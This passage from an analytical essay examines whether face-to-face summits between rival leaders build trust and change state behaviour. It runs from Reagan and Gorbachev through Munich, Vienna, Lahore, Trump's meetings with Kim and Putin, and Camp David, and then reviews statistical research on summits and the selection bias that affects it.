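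Many American officials took longer than Reagan to conclude that Soviet policy was changing. In November 1987, two weeks before Reagan signed the INF Treaty, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, wrote that it was hard to detect fundamental changes in Soviet objectives abroad. After Gorbachev announced troop cuts at the United Nations in December 1988, the head of the CIA's Soviet analysis told senators that if his office had predicted such a cut a week earlier, people would have called it crazy. Reagan had seen much the same Soviet actions as the CIA and drawn a more hopeful conclusion, which proved more accurate.

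This is the best evidence that the meetings improved Reagan's judgement. Shultz, who also spent many hours with Soviet leaders, was hopeful too, while the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never believed that Gorbachev was sincere about reform. But Shultz had favoured negotiation before he met any Soviet leaders, and he kept Weinberger from going to Geneva. Most of the people who went to the meetings were already inclined to think that talking might work, so their later optimism may owe little to what they saw there.

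The biggest agreements also did not come when the leaders trusted each other most, which suggests that personal trust was not driving events. They came closest to abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, when Reagan still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire. At the Moscow summit of 1988, the friendliest of their four summits, they could not finish a treaty on long-range weapons. The US Navy would not give up its sea-launched cruise missiles, the Soviet military resisted further concessions, and Reagan had less than a year left in office.

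### Why did Gorbachev concede so much?

Wheeler and colleagues argue that trust was necessary for the INF Treaty, though they do not claim it was enough. In their view, Gorbachev would have taken such risks only if he believed that Reagan would not exploit them. He risked his position at home as well as his country's security. If he had conceded so much and got no treaty, his hardline critics would have had a strong case against him.

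The decision of February 1987 does not fit this argument well. Four months earlier, at the Politburo meeting after Reykjavik, Yegor Ligachev, a leading member, had considered and rejected a separate deal on medium-range missiles, and his colleagues had agreed to keep the package. Gorbachev did not meet Reagan again before the Politburo reversed itself, and American conduct gave him little reason to trust Reagan more. The United States said it would stop observing an earlier arms agreement, and Gorbachev protested that it was abandoning the spirit of Reykjavik.

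The Politburo had other reasons for its reversal. Reagan's party had lost control of the Senate, and his administration was in trouble for secretly selling weapons to Iran and using the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to take advantage of this. Yakovlev argued that the package only limited Soviet options, because the Americans could present it as a final position and blame Moscow for the deadlock. Gorbachev told the Politburo that they were "doomed" to do business with the United States and had no choice. Trust in Reagan may still have contributed in the background, but a leader with very little trust in him could have made the same decision.

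Gorbachev often spoke about money. Shortly before Reykjavik he warned his advisers that without compromise they would be drawn into an arms race and lose it, because they were already "at the limit of our capabilities". Afterwards he told the Politburo that the "main thing" about an agreement would have been better conditions for economic and social development at home. The war in Afghanistan cost about $4 billion a year, and Hunt and Reynolds cite estimates that military spending consumed 20 to 30% of Soviet output. Brooks and Wohlforth add that the burden had become heavy enough for many Soviet conservatives to accept retrenchment.

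Wheeler and colleagues agree that economic weakness mattered, and doubt that Gorbachev could have won support for his policies without it. But economic decline explains only why the Soviet leadership needed some relief, not why it offered to give up nuclear weapons altogether. The Soviet Union could have cut spending at home and kept its missiles, or waited for a US president less attached to SDI. Wheeler and colleagues also argue that Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, Gorbachev's closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, would probably have continued the confrontation.

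Gorbachev's ideas help fill this gap. He and his advisers had come to think that neither superpower could be safe while the other felt threatened, and that Soviet forces had given the West good reason to be afraid. The nuclear disaster at Chernobyl in April 1986 strengthened his fear of nuclear war. Hunt and Reynolds note that Chernyaev had sketched much of the later programme as early as 1982, including leaving Afghanistan, removing medium-range missiles from Europe, cutting the armed forces and not intervening in Eastern Europe.

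So the main Soviet concessions did not come from Gorbachev's dealings with Reagan, though their meetings could have affected how quickly he made them. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev distinguished Reagan, whom he thought peaceful, from hawks who wanted military superiority. This may have made it easier for him to keep making concessions when the Americans gave little in return. According to Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, Gorbachev's confidence grew because the administration did not try to undermine the Soviet system, kept other disputes from stopping arms talks, and avoided gloating when he gave way. Gorbachev could develop this calculating kind of trust by watching how the Americans behaved between summits.

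### Trust in the state system

Ku and Mitzen (2022), in *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, argue that scholars have focused too narrowly on trust between the leaders themselves at Geneva. A handshake between two leaders can reassure the world only if people already take it for granted that each man represents a state and that his signature will still bind it after he has gone. Ku and Mitzen call this "system trust" and compare it to trust in paper money, which works because hardly anyone questions why a banknote has value.

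Some scholars see planning and public display in parts of the Geneva summit that other accounts treat as personal. Reagan's staff had planned the fireside talk in advance, including the fire. The foreign ministers signed an agreement in front of both countries' flags in a hall full of journalists. The leaders' joint statement said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which committed their governments publicly in a way that a private understanding could not. As the summits went on, polls showed that fewer Americans expected a nuclear war.

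Other documents support the point about planning. Participants were delighted when Reagan and Gorbachev came back from their fireside talk in the pool house having agreed to visit each other's countries. But Reagan's memorandum had already proposed further meetings in both countries, and Shultz had told him that agreeing on them might be the summit's most important result.

System trust cannot explain why relations improved when they did. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev had flags, a signing ceremony and an arms treaty at their Vienna summit in June 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months later. Ku and Mitzen see system trust as a condition that allows personal trust to have lasting effects, not as a rival cause. They suggest that without it, a friendship between two leaders would obligate nobody else. Their account leaves open how much of the goodwill between two leaders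 survives when one of them is replaced.

### George H. W. Bush's pause

George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice president for eight years, succeeded him in January 1989. Bush had already met Gorbachev several times, including at a lunch with Reagan in New York on the day of Gorbachev's speech about troop cuts. If a bond between leaders can pass to a successor, it should have passed to Bush.

Instead, Bush ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union, and negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons did not resume until June. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television in January that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. In April, US intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union would remain the West's main adversary for the foreseeable future. In a speech in May, Bush said he wanted to move "beyond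 containment", the policy of resisting Soviet expansion, but was looking for deeds as well as promises.

The pause is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two countries trusted each other by 1989, even though new presidents often review policy and Bush had political reasons to distinguish himself from Reagan. Reagan's confidence in Gorbachev had not spread to the government as a whole. The costly signals had not settled the matter either. By mid-February the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and the destruction of missiles was well under way, but Bush's advisers still wondered whether it was all a breathing space before renewed competition.

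Bush became more confident as he saw new evidence from Eastern Europe. In June, Poland held partly free elections, which the Communists lost badly, and the Soviet Union did not intervene. In July, after visiting Poland and Hungary, Bush proposed the meeting with Gorbachev that took place at Malta in December. By then the Berlin Wall had fallen and Soviet troops had stayed in their barracks.

Inspections under the INF Treaty continued throughout the pause. American inspectors outside the gates at Votkinsk kept checking missiles in the spring of 1989, as they had the previous autumn, because the treaty gave them the right to be there regardless of what Bush thought of Gorbachev.

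## When did personal meetings mislead leaders or make matters worse?

Reagan and Gorbachev both turned out to want an agreement, so several other summits are better evidence of what happens when one leader deceives the other, or sincerely promises something he cannot deliver.

### Chamberlain and Hitler, 1938

In September 1938 Germany was threatening to invade Czechoslovakia, supposedly to protect the ethnic Germans in the Sudetenland, a Czechoslovak border region. On 15 September Chamberlain flew to Hitler's mountain retreat at Berchtesgaden and talked with him for almost three hours. Two days later the British government sent his conclusions to the Australian prime minister in a secret telegram, *Lord Stanley, U.K. Secretary of State for Dominion Affairs* (Stanley, 1938). Chamberlain thought Hitler would fight for the Sudeten Germans' right to join Germany, even at the risk of a world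 war. Hitler had assured him that he had no further territorial aims that would endanger Europe. Chamberlain judged from Hitler's character that if Britain first accepted this right in principle, Hitler would then agree to reasonable conditions for putting it into practice.

Hitler's orders contradict much of this. On 30 May he had signed a directive, later read out by prosecutors at the Nuremberg trials, announcing his "unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia by military action in the near future". According to the transcript on the history site PHDN, the directive made it the politicians' job to wait for a suitable moment or bring one about. A draft directive of 18 June added that Hitler would act only if convinced that France would not march and Britain would not intervene. He may have grown bolder over the summer. But he gained by exaggerating both his moderation and his readiness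 for a world war, and Chamberlain believed both claims.

Hitler also learned Chamberlain's position at Berchtesgaden. In the minutes excerpted in The National Archives' *Source 2c*, Chamberlain tells him that he personally has nothing to say in principle against separating the Sudeten Germans from the rest of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain mentioned that Britain might become involved in a war, but his concession gave Hitler a reason to think it would not. Holmes notes that when leaders meet in person, each can read the other, and here that helped Hitler.

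Chamberlain's prediction about reasonable conditions proved wrong within a week. When he returned to Germany on 22 September to meet Hitler at Bad Godesberg, Hitler demanded more. British officials explained in the *Note of Meeting of U.K. and Dominions Representatives* (1938) that Hitler wanted immediate possession of some districts where fewer than half the people were German, and wanted to restrict voting in a plebiscite to people who had lived in the area in 1918. Chamberlain was still convinced that Hitler's aims were limited and mainly racial, and hoped that settling the Czech question would lead to a general European settlement.

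The French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, had not been at Berchtesgaden, but he judged Hitler better. The UK Cabinet's *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1938) record his suspicion that Hitler really wanted to dominate central and south-eastern Europe, and to break up Czechoslovakia completely to do so. Some British ministers suspected the same.

Daladier still agreed to hand over the Sudetenland. So did Alfred Duff Cooper, the navy minister, who told the Cabinet that Hitler could always stir up more trouble, but that war was so appalling that it was right to postpone it. Chamberlain's faith in Hitler therefore explains less of the decision than people often assume. Distrust mainly affected what the French asked for in return. Daladier insisted that Britain guarantee what was left of Czechoslovakia, although the British war secretary saw no way to carry out such a promise.

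Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed at Munich at the end of September 1938 to transfer the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia to Germany. On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, and Britain did not enforce its guarantee to Czechoslovakia. Hitler had been just as reassuring about Poland, which he invaded in September 1939. British documents reproduced by ibiblio list seven speeches between May 1935 and January 1939 in which he expressed satisfaction at better relations with Poland.

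### Holmes's defence of his theory

Munich is the obvious counterexample to Holmes's theory. Holmes defends the theory by arguing that Hitler was an exceptionally capable deceiver and that Chamberlain sensed Hitler's ruthlessness but set the intuition aside.

The main evidence for Holmes's view is a letter in which Chamberlain told his sister that he could rely on Hitler's word, despite the "hardness and ruthlessness" he thought he saw in Hitler's face. This is weak support, because Hitler had just spent much of the afternoon threatening war, and anyone reading a transcript would also have called him ruthless. Chamberlain misjudged whether Hitler would keep his promises, which a ruthless man may still do.

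The point about skilled deceivers is more plausible, but it means a leader can learn much less from a meeting. In the earlier example of 1,000 rivals, 80% of the 300 sincere ones and 16% of the rest made a good impression, so a good impression raised the probability that a rival was sincere to 0.68. Suppose instead that half of the 700 insincere rivals are skilled liars who make a good impression as often as sincere rivals do. Then 240 sincere rivals make a good impression, along with 56 ordinary liars and 280 skilled ones. The probability rises only to 0.42, well below the trust threshold of 2/3. Skilled liars are probably more common among leaders of dictatorships than in the general population.

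In a book extract published by Scroll.in, Malcolm Gladwell asks why long contact with Hitler did not help Chamberlain judge him. Winston Churchill, who never met Hitler, judged him much more accurately. Other people who met Hitler could provide a better test of whether contact was misleading, and it did not fool all of them. Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin when Hitler came to power, sent London a stark warning in April 1933, based largely on Hitler's book *Mein Kampf*. Nevile Henderson, who held the same post from 1937, wrote in a memoir republished by Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2019) that he refused to give up hope in German good faith until the occupation of Prague.

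The two ambassadors reached opposite conclusions, and the more accurate one relied heavily on a written source. Holmes could reply that Henderson was a worse observer. To test this, researchers would have to rate visitors' emotional intelligence and narcissism from records made before they met Hitler. Other researchers, without knowing those ratings, would then judge how accurate the visitors' first reports were. If the visitors rated as better observers had not read Hitler more accurately, that would weaken the theory. Enough diplomats and politicians wrote about meeting Hitler for such a test. Even if Chamberlain did read Hitler correctly, he ignored his intuition, so it did not protect Britain.

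### Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1961

Whereas Chamberlain trusted his rival too much, Kennedy came away alarmed from his meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961. The main dispute was over Berlin, where American, British and French troops held the western half of a city deep inside East Germany. Khrushchev said that by December he would sign a treaty with East Germany ending the Western powers' right of access to the city. He called his decision irrevocable, and Kennedy replied that it would be a cold winter.

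Khrushchev wanted the West to give way, so he had a reason to exaggerate how far he would go. Kennedy took the threat seriously, and in July he asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence and for authority to call up reserves. In August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. Khrushchev withdrew his deadline in October and never signed a treaty that ended Western access. Kennedy may therefore have overestimated Khrushchev's determination, but Khrushchev may also have meant the threat and dropped it because of Kennedy's response.

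The popular claim that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba because he had found Kennedy weak in Vienna is hard to establish. Kennedy told the journalist James Reston that he thought Khrushchev had treated him roughly there because of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba that April. If he was right, Khrushchev already had a low opinion of him when they met.

The political scientist Eric Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. He found that material actions shaped policymakers' perceptions more than any diplomatic communication, though private messages conveyed information more precisely than public ones. This suggests that the Vienna meeting shaped the crisis less than its reputation implies. The meeting did not cause the crisis, which began in November 1958 when Khrushchev first issued an ultimatum over Berlin, but it failed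 to calm it and probably made it worse.

### Accurate impressions that did not last

A leader can read a rival correctly and still be wrong about what the rival's country will do. India's prime minister, Vajpayee, and Pakistan's, Sharif, formed a bond in September 1998, four months after both countries tested nuclear weapons. In January 1999 an Indian crowd gave the visiting Pakistani cricket team a standing ovation for winning, which van de Wetering mentions as a sign that public feeling was also changing. In February Vajpayee rode a bus across the border to Lahore, where he and Sharif agreed to step up talks on Kashmir and to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles.

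At the time of the Lahore meeting, Pakistan's army was already preparing to seize, or was seizing, mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops left empty in winter. India discovered the intruders in May. Hundreds of soldiers died before Prime Minister Sharif agreed in July, under American pressure, to withdraw. In October the army chief, Musharraf, overthrew him. Musharraf later said he had briefed Sharif about the operation, but Sharif denied knowing of the army's plans, so it remains uncertain how sincere Sharif was at Lahore.

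Wheeler, responding to the reviews in Jervis and colleagues, argues that the trust between Vajpayee and Sharif was real. He divides trustworthiness into intent, integrity and capacity, and thinks Sharif lacked only capacity. In the model of trust, if Vajpayee had been 90% sure that Sharif was sincere, but Sharif had only a 60% chance of controlling his army, the chance that Pakistan would cooperate would have been 54%, below the threshold of 2/3. Even if Vajpayee had read Sharif's mind perfectly and found him sincere, the chance would have been only 60%, still below the threshold.

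An impression can also become outdated. After meeting Putin in Slovenia in June 2001, Bush told reporters that he had found him "very straightforward and trustworthy". Putin, a former KGB officer, had told Bush about a cross from his mother that survived a fire at his country house. Putin stood to gain from Bush's good opinion, since he wanted Western governments to stop criticising Russia's war in Chechnya.

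Bush's good impression of Putin seemed correct at first. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Putin shared intelligence and accepted American bases in Central Asia. When Bush announced that December that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, Putin called it a mistake but did little in response. Relations later worsened, and in 2008 Russia went to war with Georgia. Wheeler lists Russia's grievances, including NATO's expansion and American uses of force from Kosovo to Iraq. Putin may have hidden hostile aims in 2001, or he may have developed them later, in which case Bush could not have detected them in 2001.

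William & Mary quotes Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, as saying that Bush naively trusted Putin and was betrayed. In her memoir, however, Rice wrote that the White House could never escape the perception that this had happened. She regretted the wording of Bush's remark about Putin but did not say that Bush had misjudged him in 2001.

### Trump's meetings with Kim and Putin

Governments usually prepare summits carefully and hold them only when officials expect some agreement. Janice Gross Stein notes in Jervis and colleagues that Trump and Kim skipped most of this preparation in 2018 and relied on their meetings to break the deadlock. After the Singapore summit, Trump declared that there was no longer a nuclear threat from North Korea. South Korean officials reported that Kim had "unwavering trust" in Trump.

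Kim had much to gain by appearing sincere. Trump could relax sanctions and stop military exercises, while Kim could pause his tests without giving up any weapons. But Kim may not have needed to lie. He had promised to work towards the denuclearisation of the whole Korean peninsula, which North Korea has long taken to include an end to American nuclear protection of the South. Wheeler also points to a disagreement over the order of events. On one reading of its position, North Korea wanted trust to develop before it disarmed, while the United States would trust it only after it had taken verifiable steps.

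Trump and Kim's friendliness did not settle their dispute over North Korea's nuclear weapons. At Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex if the most damaging sanctions ended, and Trump refused. In April Kim accused the United States of bad faith. The United States had also continued to hold military exercises with South Korea, though on a smaller scale, which gave the North Koreans another reason to doubt Trump's assurances. On 4 May, the day of a North Korean missile test, Trump wrote that Kim "does not want to break his promise to me". North Korea kept its weapons, and in 2022 it resumed testing intercontinental missiles. The summits helped produce a pause in such tests and a period of lower tension, which had some value, but Trump was wrong to believe that Kim would disarm.

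At their Helsinki summit in July 2018, Trump said Putin had been "extremely strong and powerful" in denying that Russia had interfered in the 2016 US election, although American intelligence agencies had concluded that it had. Nikki Haley, Trump's ambassador to the United Nations, said the United States did not trust Putin and never would.

By July 2025, Trump was trying to end Russia's war in Ukraine and had noticed that Putin's actions often didn't match what he said in conversation. He told reporters that he would come home and tell his wife about a wonderful talk with Putin, and she would reply that another city had just been hit. Before meeting Putin at a military base in Anchorage, Alaska, on 15 August, Trump demanded a ceasefire and threatened severe consequences if Putin did not agree to end the war. After they met for nearly three hours, he dropped the demand and said it would be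 better to go straight to a peace agreement, as Putin preferred. Three days later, a microphone picked up Trump telling the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that he thought Putin wanted to make a deal for him.

Putin could gain from this belief whether or not he intended to make peace, because Russia could keep fighting while negotiators talked and Trump held back new sanctions. Trump hoped that Putin would next meet Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but the two did not meet that year. In September Trump said Putin had let him down. In October he announced another summit, in Budapest, then cancelled it and imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies. He complained that his good conversations with Putin "don't go anywhere". Negotiations resumed in November around an American peace plan, but the war was still going on in early 2026.

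Putin may have sincerely wanted a deal, but only on terms that Ukraine would not accept. In that case, Trump read Putin's mood correctly but misunderstood what it meant. The mistake did less damage than it might have, because Trump had not given up anything in Anchorage that he could not later restore. But Ukraine suffered most of the harm from the delay, and a leader may take greater risks based on an impression when another country would suffer if it proved wrong.

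### Camp David and the meeting that never took place

In September 1978 Jimmy Carter brought Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. The two men quarrelled so badly in the first few days that Carter stopped trying to make them negotiate face to face. For the remaining ten days or so, he and his staff carried drafts between the two delegations, revising a single American text more than twenty times. The two countries agreed on a framework for peace and signed a treaty the following March.

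Begin and Sadat never bonded, but their personal relations with Carter mattered. When Sadat packed to leave, Carter went to his cabin and warned him that leaving would end their friendship and damage Egypt's relations with the United States. Sadat stayed. On the last day, when Begin was holding out over a letter about Jerusalem, Carter brought him signed photographs for his grandchildren, each with the child's name on it. Begin was visibly moved and soon accepted a revised letter. Both stories come largely from Carter, who had reason to remember his own part as important. His warning to Sadat was also a threat from a superpower, which might have worked without the friendship.

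Holmes and Yarhi-Milo argue in *The Psychological Logic of Peace Summits* (2016) that empathy shapes the outcome of negotiations like these. Empathy here means understanding how a situation looks and feels to another person, which doesn't require liking them. This helps explain Camp David, because Carter could understand what Begin and Sadat each needed even when the two could not bear to talk to each other. Empathy would also be more useful than bonding for leaders who dislike each other.

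The effect of empathy is hard to separate from the effect of the terms on offer. In 1978, Egypt wanted the Sinai peninsula back, Israel wanted peace with its strongest neighbour, and both could have what they wanted most. The Israeli and Palestinian leaders whom Bill Clinton brought to Camp David in July 2000 had to settle Jerusalem and the fate of the refugees, and they failed. A more empathetic mediator might have done better, but the problem was also much harder. Holmes considers several rival explanations for the 1978 agreement, including costly signals and "ripeness", the idea that enemies settle when continuing the conflict has become too painful for both.

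Camp David also produced a serious misunderstanding between Carter and Begin. On the second-to-last night, Carter thought Begin had promised to build no new settlements in the West Bank while negotiations over Palestinian self-government continued. Begin maintained that he had promised only a three-month pause. If both were honest about what they remembered, they had come away from a late-night conversation with different ideas of what Begin had promised. The written terms for Israel's withdrawal from Sinai, with fixed stages and outside monitors, held up much better.

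In Wheeler's case study of the United States and Iran, the leaders dealt with each other only at a distance. In 2009 Obama sent Iranians a New Year message offering a fresh start, and wrote privately to Khamenei. Khamenei replied in public that Iran would change if the United States did. That October, negotiators provisionally agreed that Iran would send most of its enriched uranium abroad and later receive fuel for a research reactor. Iran then asked to keep the uranium until the fuel arrived, because it feared the other side would not deliver. Brazil and Turkey negotiated another version in May 2010, but by then Iran had enriched more uranium. The United States rejected this version and won new UN sanctions in June.

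Wheeler suggests that a meeting might have helped Obama and Khamenei recognise each other's fears, but Khamenei's distrust of Washington was part of the reason they never met. Iran signed a nuclear agreement in 2015 without a meeting between them. Van de Wetering quotes Wheeler's view that interpersonal trust helped make the agreement possible but was not sufficient. Any such trust must have been between other people, such as the foreign ministers, who had spent many months negotiating. Obama's successor, Trump, withdrew from the agreement in 2018 despite any trust the negotiators had built.

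### What separates accurate impressions from mistaken ones?

| Meeting | What the leader concluded | What the rival could gain by deceiving | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chamberlain and Hitler, 1938** | Hitler's aims were limited | Territory without a war | Germany occupied Prague |
| **Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1961** | Khrushchev might fight over Berlin | Western concessions | Khrushchev dropped his deadline |
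| **Vajpayee and Sharif, 1999** | Sharif wanted peace | Surprise at Kargil | Pakistan's army attacked |
| **Bush and Putin, 2001** | Putin was trustworthy | Less criticism over Chechnya | Cooperation, then hostility |
| **Trump and Kim, 2018–19** | Kim would disarm | Relief from sanctions and exercises | North Korea kept its weapons |
| **Trump and Putin, 2025** | Putin wanted a deal | Time and no new sanctions | The war continued |
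| **Begin and Sadat, 1978** | Neither trusted the other | Better terms | A lasting peace |

Hopeful impressions misled leaders most clearly when the rival could benefit immediately from being believed and had to give up little that would be hard to reverse. Hitler, Kim in 2018 and Putin in 2025 were in this position. These are only three cases, and Trump made the judgment in two of them, so they may partly reflect how he judges people. By contrast, Gorbachev's promises came with concessions that inspectors could check, and Egypt and Israel had monitors in Sinai. Those two cases are evidence for the value of verification at least as much as for the value of judging a rival in person.

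The evidence that a leader's ability to deliver on promises matters comes almost entirely from Kargil. The claim that an accurate impression of a leader can go out of date depends on one uncertain interpretation of Putin in 2001. The idea that a mediator can replace a personal bond between rival leaders is based on Camp David, where the mediator could also offer both sides American aid.

Neither the amount of contact nor a leader's desire for success reliably distinguishes the meetings that misled leaders from those that did not. Chamberlain met Hitler three times in two weeks and judged him no better, while Vajpayee's bond with Sharif took three meetings to form. Chamberlain and Trump had staked their reputations on peace and saw what they hoped to see, but Reagan also badly wanted an agreement, and he was right about Gorbachev. In none of these cases is it clear that a leader's impression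 of his rival revealed anything true that he could not have learned from the rival's record and interests.

Scholars also remember these meetings because they ended dramatically, so the cases cannot show how often leaders are fooled. The table has only seven meetings, while four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the rival could keep his promises and whether others could check them, can combine in 16 ways. Several quite different rules would therefore fit all seven meetings.

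## Do summits change what states do?

Researchers who study hundreds of meetings do not have to rely on a few famous ones, but they face a selection problem. Leaders often choose to meet when their officials have nearly finished an agreement or when relations are already improving, so the cooperation that follows might have happened anyway.

Summits can appear to produce agreements even if they have no effect, because leaders may meet more often when an agreement is already close. Imagine 100 pairs of rival states. In half of them, officials are close to an agreement, and 80% of these pairs will sign one within a year. In the other half, talks are deadlocked and only 10% will sign. These rates are the same whether or not the leaders meet. Suppose leaders meet in 40 of the pairs that are close to agreement and in 10 of the deadlocked ones. Of the 50 pairs whose leaders met, 33 sign an agreement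 (66%), compared with 12 of the 50 whose leaders did not (24%), a difference of 42 percentage points.

A researcher who knew which talks were going well could compare pairs whose talks were going similarly and would find no difference, but governments usually keep this information secret. The same error can also make summits look harmful. If leaders met in 40 of the deadlocked pairs and only 10 of the others, the percentages would be reversed.

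### Who meets whom

Lebovic and Saunders (2016) found in *The Diplomatic Core* that foreign visits by US presidents and secretaries of state from 1946 to 2010 mostly followed stable national interests and diplomatic routine. Presidents tended to go where their secretaries of state had already been, as one would expect if officials usually do the preparatory work. In a later article, *Trump and Diplomacy*, Saunders and Lebovic write that the usual destinations are allies, trading partners and countries with large military budgets. Even in a crisis, US leaders are more likely to fly to London, Paris or Geneva than to confront an adversary.

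Most visits in the large datasets are between friendly governments, and rivals may meet for different reasons. *Travel to allies or adversaries* (Lee and Kim 2024) found that American leaders spent more time visiting allies when those allies faced security crises, while domestic politics did more to explain visits to adversaries. *The Cold War Tango* (Fehrs 2024) similarly found that US and Soviet leaders' time in office and job security mattered more to whether they wanted a summit than strategic or economic concerns did. This makes it harder to separate the effects of a summit from the conditions that led to it, because a leader who is secure at home may be freer both to meet a rival and to make concessions.

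### Visits, survival in office and public opinion

The best-known statistical result, from Malis and Smith's *State Visits and Leader Survival* (2021), concerns whether leaders keep their jobs. Malis and Smith assume that a US president gains from a deal only if the other leader stays in power long enough to deliver. Agreeing to meet therefore shows the president's confidence that the leader will survive. This gives domestic opponents considering a coup or an uprising reason to hesitate, since the US government may know something they do not.

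Malis and Smith followed 1,156 leaders between 1960 and 2013. After controlling for economic growth, unrest, elections, American aid and other public signs of a leader's strength, they found that meeting the US president, either in the leader's own country or in the United States, was associated with a 51 to 70% lower risk of losing office.

Selection must explain some of this, as Malis and Smith acknowledge. In the 1970s the United States kept sending aid to Nicaragua's dictator, Anastasio Somoza, but presidents stopped meeting him as his hold on power weakened. Malis and Smith argue that selection cannot be the whole explanation, because the link between visits and survival is strongest in unstable countries, where survival should be hardest to predict. This is suggestive, but a president might visit during unrest only when he has unusually good information that the leader will survive,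 in which case selection would also be strongest in unstable countries.

Malis and Smith also found small changes in policy. After their leaders met the U.S. president, governments voted slightly more like the United States at the United Nations. They also bought more American goods, about 3% more after their leader visited the United States and 6% more after a U.S. president visited them. Malis and Smith interpret these changes as concessions made in return for the visit, an exchange that requires no personal trust.

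Other researchers avoided the selection problem in a study of public opinion. Between 2008 and 2018, Gallup happened to be conducting surveys in 38 countries when a foreign leader arrived. Nobody had timed the interviews to fit the 86 visits, so the researchers could fairly compare people interviewed in the five days before a visit with those interviewed in the five days after. Among 32,456 respondents, approval of the visiting leader rose by 2.3 percentage points, and the increase lasted up to about 20 days. There was no effect in the 17 visits for which the researchers could not confirm any media coverage of the leader's public events, so publicity probably caused the change.

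This is good evidence that visits affect opinion, because the date of a summit is unrelated to Gallup's schedule. Summit dates do depend heavily on how negotiations are going, so the same method cannot show whether visits affect treaties.

### Wars and treaties between rivals

Very few statistical studies have tested whether meetings between rival leaders change how their states behave. The closest is Druckman and Wallensteen's *Summit Meetings* (2017), which compares the number of meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders each year with the number of armed conflicts in which either country was fighting. It covers about 104 meetings, from Tehran in 1943 to Brisbane in 2014.

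After the Cold War, years with more summits also had more of these conflicts, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). The relationship was about as strong for conflicts in the year before the summits as in the year after. Druckman and Wallensteen conclude that wars prompt leaders to meet but that the meetings do not reduce the wars.

This is weak evidence that personal trust doesn't matter, because the conflicts were not between the United States and Russia. Boris Yeltsin and Bill Clinton could have trusted each other completely without ending Russia's war in Chechnya. The analysis also covers only about 25 years and gives a ten-minute conversation in Brisbane the same weight as three days in Tehran. Druckman and Wallensteen leave the effect of summits on arms control treaties to future research, though personal trust would be more likely to affect those treaties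 than these conflicts.

Frequent meetings were not enough to keep the United States and Russia on good terms. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson met Soviet leaders twice between them in eight years. George W. Bush met Russian leaders 29 times in eight years, and Obama met them 24 times in his first six. Relations still deteriorated under Bush and Obama, though they might have deteriorated faster without the meetings.

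Older studies did not settle the question either. In 1964 Johan Galtung reported that rival leaders met less often when the world was divided into hostile blocs. But Druckman and Wallensteen point out that he ended his most hostile period in May 1955, two months before the great powers held a summit, so his choice of dates helped produce the result. In 1977 William Thompson and George Modelski examined 124 great-power summits and found no link between how often leaders met and either military spending or the intensity of conflict.

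More recent work offers only indirect evidence. *Leader similarity and international conflict* compares pairs of leaders on 58 features of their backgrounds and lives. Between 1946 and 2004, countries whose leaders were more alike had fewer militarised disputes with each other. Similar leaders may find it easier to trust each other, but the study did not measure trust. *Leader Similarity and International Sanctions* (2026) still describes statistical evidence that leaders matter in international politics as "comparatively scarce".

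Moyer, Meisel and colleagues (2025) say that a lack of research has made it harder to understand how leaders' visits affect conflict between states. Their paper, *When heads of government and state (HOGS) fly*, introduced the first global dataset of leaders' foreign travel, which may help researchers compare rivals whose leaders met against similar rivals whose leaders did not. *How Diplomacy Reshapes Online Discourse* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for online discussion, comparing discussion of North Korea around its summits with the United States to discussion of China, Iran and Russia. This removes the effect of events that changed discussion of all four countries. Using the same method to study treaties would still give the wrong answer if the rivals who met had already been moving towards an agreement.

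### How summits can work without trust

A summit gives officials a deadline. Before the leaders meet, ministries that have argued for months over a clause must settle it or ask the leaders to. Diplomats call such a summit an "action-forcing event". Druckman and Wallensteen suggest that Reykjavik had this effect after it ended, when officials in the defence and foreign ministries and the intelligence services turned the leaders' broad ideas into the INF Treaty. Shultz and Shevardnadze met more than 40 times before and between the summits. A deadline can work even if the leaders detest each other, but it can also lead officials to agree on vague wording to have something to sign.

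Publicity can make a promise harder to abandon. Roseanne McManus's *Making it personal* (2018) found that visits by leaders of major powers to weaker states between 1950 and 2007 helped to deter attacks on the states visited. She argues that a leader who publicly supports a country would suffer personally for deserting it. A public promise to a rival could work in the same way if someone at home would punish the leader for breaking it. A Cold War critique, the Heritage Foundation's *Superpower Summitry and Its Perils*, noted that the American press put a president "in a fishbowl", while the Kremlin could control what Soviet citizens expected from a summit. The same televised promise was therefore a stronger sign of commitment from an American president than from a Soviet leader.

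Some leaders mainly want to be seen with a powerful counterpart. In 1978 the British government advised the Queen that a state visit by the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceausescu was a "mandatory" part of an arms deal. According to *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2024), leaders frequently make concessions to obtain such public displays of support. A rival might make a concession for the same reason, so it would be poor evidence that the rival intended to keep any promise made at the meeting. Agreeing to meet is not much evidence of sincerity either. Meetings take up a lot of time, and recent US presidents have spent about a third of their days in office visiting or hosting foreign leaders, but a summit takes as much time from an insincere leader as from a sincere one.

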